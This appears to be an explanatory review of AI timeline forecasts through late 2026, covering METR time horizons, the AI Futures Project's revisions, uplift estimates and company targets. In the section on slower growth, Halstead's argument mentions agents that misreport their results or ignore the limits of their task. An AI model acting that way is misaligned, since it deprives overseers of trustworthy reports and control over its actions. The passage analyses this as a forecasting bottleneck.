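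The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI also reported several times as much code per contributor as before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

OpenAI says such gains may not speed up research by the same amount, because as agents take over some tasks, those they cannot do fill more of a researcher's time and delay the rest. If agents did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast, however much code the agents wrote.

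### Software outside the AI companies

Ordinary software firms provide another test, because their products reach users whether or not AI research speeds up. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

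A release also needs testing, review and a decision about what to build, and agents may have sped up these steps much less than coding. Some releases may also have become larger, in which case counting them would understate the additional work. The downloads are harder to explain this way, since they depend on whether people want the software.

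## How forecasts changed, and what they say about 2027

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier for the third time in 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. In 2025 the group had moved its dates later by several years. METR's time horizons kept rising throughout, so most of these changes come from how forecasters turn that trend into a date.

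### From a time horizon to a date

A forecast based on time horizons needs four inputs: the horizon today, its doubling time, a judgement about whether later doublings will come faster, and the horizon at which an agent could do all of a company's coding. With a constant doubling time of d months, a starting horizon H₀ grows after t months to

H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

METR's lower bound for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was 16 hours at 50% success. The table projects that figure forward 20 months, to December 2027.

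| Doubling time | Number of doublings | 50% horizon in December 2027 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | About 116 hours | Three weeks |
| 4 months | 5 | About 510 hours | Three months |
| 89 days | 6.8 | About 1,840 hours | Eleven months |

Forecasters have taken all three doubling times from METR's data, using different periods, and the results differ by a factor of 16.

Doublings may also speed up. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon in December 2027 is about 1,530 hours instead of 510. All the doublings together then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in August 2029. The AI Futures Project prefers this kind of curve because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, and no finite horizon could describe such a system. If AI does get that good, the trend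 must bend upwards at some point, but we can't tell from this argument when.

The last input is the hardest to estimate. The group's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought this would require an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, while Lifland thought it would require 125 years. The next table shows when an agent would reach each threshold at a constant rate, starting from Naam's estimate of about four hours for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon.

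| Required 80% horizon | 7-month doublings | 4-month doublings | 89-day doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2031 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 125 working years | Mid-2035 | Mid-2031 | Early 2030 |

Lifland did a similar exercise with the group's full model, in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's median inputs gave June 2028. Changing only the current doubling time, from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5, moved the date to October 2028. Then raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years moved it to December 2029, a month later than the result with Lifland's own inputs. The seven extra doublings would have taken 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but they took 14 because doublings speed up in the model.

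The two men disagree about the threshold partly because Lifland thinks an automated coder would have to be more reliable. They also count time differently for work that many people do in parallel. A 125-year task could be a year's work for 125 engineers.

The assumption about whether later doublings get easier or harder matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this single setting could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33, which makes it easier to understand, although a forecaster still has to guess some of the eight.

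### Why the dates moved later in 2025

The group published two versions of its timelines model with *AI 2027*. The versions' median dates for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, were 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the models left something out. In July 2025, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, after the group corrected errors in its model and METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

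The larger change came in December with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's median inputs, the earlier model, which extended METR's trend, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings sped up and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model predicted December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year difference between the new model and the faster version of the old one as follows.

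| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI help before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates for several inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year item is mainly a correction. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software kept improving twice as fast forever. The model also overstated how much AI would speed up research before it reached the level of a superhuman coder. An agent halfway to that level got half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if the final speed-up were fivefold, that agent would already make research about 2.2 times as fast. About half of that overstatement came from a programming error.

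Only about 0.6 years of the five came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the group had expected. The December forecast is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had slowed, and better evidence that the April 2025 dates relied on a faulty account of how much early agents would speed up research.

News reports often presented the change as a delay from 2027 to the 2030s. TechCentral.ie, for example, wrote that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. The AI Futures Project objected to similar articles because they compared the authors' most likely year in April 2025 with a later median. Some articles also presented results from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's opinion. The table gives both men's medians for AGI, which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

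| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Even in December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away. He mostly went with the model's forecast but widened its range, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

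### Why they moved earlier in 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to METR's enlarged task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men shortened their estimates of how long horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

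Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by roughly six months at his new doubling rate. Part of his revision therefore reflects his judgement of one model rather than a change in the trend.

By then the group wanted a better starting point than time horizons. When a reader asked what would change its forecasts, the AI Futures Project said that a solid trend in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, would be significantly better than METR's trend. In August it began to use one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and U for an automated coder, the time remaining is

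t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. This requires log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. In the full model, growth gradually speeds up. The uplift method gave Kokotajlo a median of October 2027, a 10th percentile of November 2026 and a 90th percentile of May 2031, according to a reader who quoted the forecast page to the AI Futures Project.

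The target for uplift is less arbitrary than a choice between one year and 125 years, but the starting value is very uncertain. METR's second trial of coding tools implied an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026. If the true starting value were 1.04, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

The figure in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo raised this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, then settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the simple formula gives November 2027 instead of May 2028.

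There is still little outside evidence on uplift. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

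The August update also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Readers thought this was the weakest of the three methods because sales can grow through wider adoption or generous financing even if the models don't improve. Another reader objected to the uplift method, arguing that however much AI speeds up programmers, this does not show that it can work without them. The group replied that AI was taking over coding gradually, so uplift should indicate how much of the work remains.

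All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might still have favoured their existing views. Events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

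The November update followed from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now consider it likely in 2027.

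This is a large change to base mostly on one study. METR's low estimate would put the speed-up behind the scenario rather than ahead of it, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. The group wrote its update quickly and said its modelling might contain errors, though it doubted they would change the conclusion.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra had to revise her forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised that estimate because the recent trend might be faster.

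METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she raised her guess for the time horizon to more than 100 hours.

Both predictions are hard to check because METR's old suite could not measure either value. Starting from 16 hours in April, a time horizon that doubled every four months would reach a little over 70 hours by the end of December, and one that doubled every 89 days would reach about 130. The January median therefore looks much too low, while the revised median requires progress near the fastest rate METR has reported.

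Cotra also doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project usually splits into parts that different people can work on at once, and a project of several years almost always does. If the split were perfect, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could manage one another and make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise much faster than its usual doubling rate.

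She does not expect this to work completely, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, the argument is a concrete reason why doublings could speed up. Lifland's threshold of 125 years could also be closer than it sounds, if most of a project that long consists of jobs that take a few weeks.

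In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research by the end of 2026, and after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right. With a few weeks of the year left, AI does not yet carry out all AI research. METR found that AI at Anthropic still sped up research mainly by assisting people.

### Other forecasts and the companies' own targets

Forecasts for "AGI" often concern different events. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's December post, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The difference in wording moved the median by 69 years, though full automation might seem likely to follow fairly soon after the first milestone. A reader of the August update reported that the median for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033 as of 4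 September 2026.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. In its survey on 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But some people expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, and more benchmark results will not settle that disagreement. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company that Erdil and Barnett helped to found.

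AI companies mostly give earlier dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target is partly a spending plan and partly a message to investors, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50% and others sound more tentative. Its author expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. He thought it more likely that AI in early 2027 would make research engineering about twice as fast and succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

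Progress at OpenAI roughly fits the second of these expectations. Working alone, its agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 35% in October, so the odds of success rose 3.6-fold in seven months. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the success rate would pass 50% in February 2027. A full day is at the upper end of the four-to-eight-hour range, so agents would reach 50% on day-long tasks a little later.

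Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, changed his forecast in October. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he now thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better successor that does the same, is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI | Early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI preferable to the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
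| Jack Clark, October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely 2027 than 2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 (median) |

Some who found METR's study convincing changed their forecasts less than the AI Futures Project did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the reaction was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

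### Reasons to expect slower growth

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the time-horizon trend would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning since 2024, which could explain why progress sped up on many benchmarks at once, but they cannot keep increasing it at that rate. While reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training, a company can increase that tenfold by taking a little from elsewhere. Once it uses half, its share can at most double. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and progress should return to something like its long-run rate.

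This limits how far companies can take Kokotajlo's original idea of scaling up agency training. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's results by February 2026, but it could still come in 2027. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time in April. Doubling times of six or seven months on METR's new tasks would be good evidence of a slowdown, particularly if companies' total spending on computing power was still growing.

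Other inputs may grow more slowly too. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. It expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push this later, before counting any help from AI. Lifland adds that companies may run short of training data in areas where AI-written text is a poor substitute.

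Naam's objection is about usefulness rather than speed. He put the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real research tasks at 16 minutes for October. If it is still under an hour at the end of 2027 while benchmark horizons reach hundreds of hours, he will have been right that the extrapolations measure something other than the ability to do a job. A rise to several hours would suggest that unclear requests and faulty tools held the agents back in 2026.

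Brendan Halstead, who joined the AI Futures Project's forecasts in August, suggested that trustworthiness could become the bottleneck. An agent that is technically skilled but misreports its results or ignores the limits of its task needs constant checking. If honesty and judgement improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift will slow even if benchmark scores keep rising. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an early example. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered this to 60%, partly because of the trustworthiness problem and partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of.

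### Reasons to expect faster growth

Faster growth depends mainly on AI speeding up AI research, which in turn depends on whether agents acquire research taste as well as coding skill. P-Zero Research's TasteVal, the test that influenced Clark, measures part of research taste. It has eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and compares models with 24 experts from companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. NDTV reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt, and that the models' measured taste had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

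*AI 2027* describes the agents of early 2027 as still having mediocre taste, so this result is ahead of the scenario if it holds up. But TasteVal covers only designing experiments and interpreting the results. It leaves out choosing the problem, where agents were still weak on METR's evaluation-design test and in the judgment of OpenAI's own researchers. A strong sign of faster growth in 2027 would be a company crediting an agent with the central idea of a new model, with enough detail for others to judge the claim.

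Outsiders could also look for the acceleration in public models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all the leading companies, the score should rise by nearly 30 points a year. Faster progress at Anthropic alone would fit Naam's view that the company was partly catching up.

Kokotajlo's August estimates give a more specific test. He expects a doubling time of five months, which would take an uplift of 2 to about 5 by June 2027. A doubling time of ten months would take it to only about 3. Measuring the difference requires programmers who will do some of their work without AI, and METR already had trouble finding them in 2025.

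Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically possible. Its November forecast for 2027 makes a similar exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments hold back training for much of 2027 and there is no automated researcher by the end of the year, that will not show the forecast was wrong. It would be fairer to judge the forecast by the progress made between pauses.
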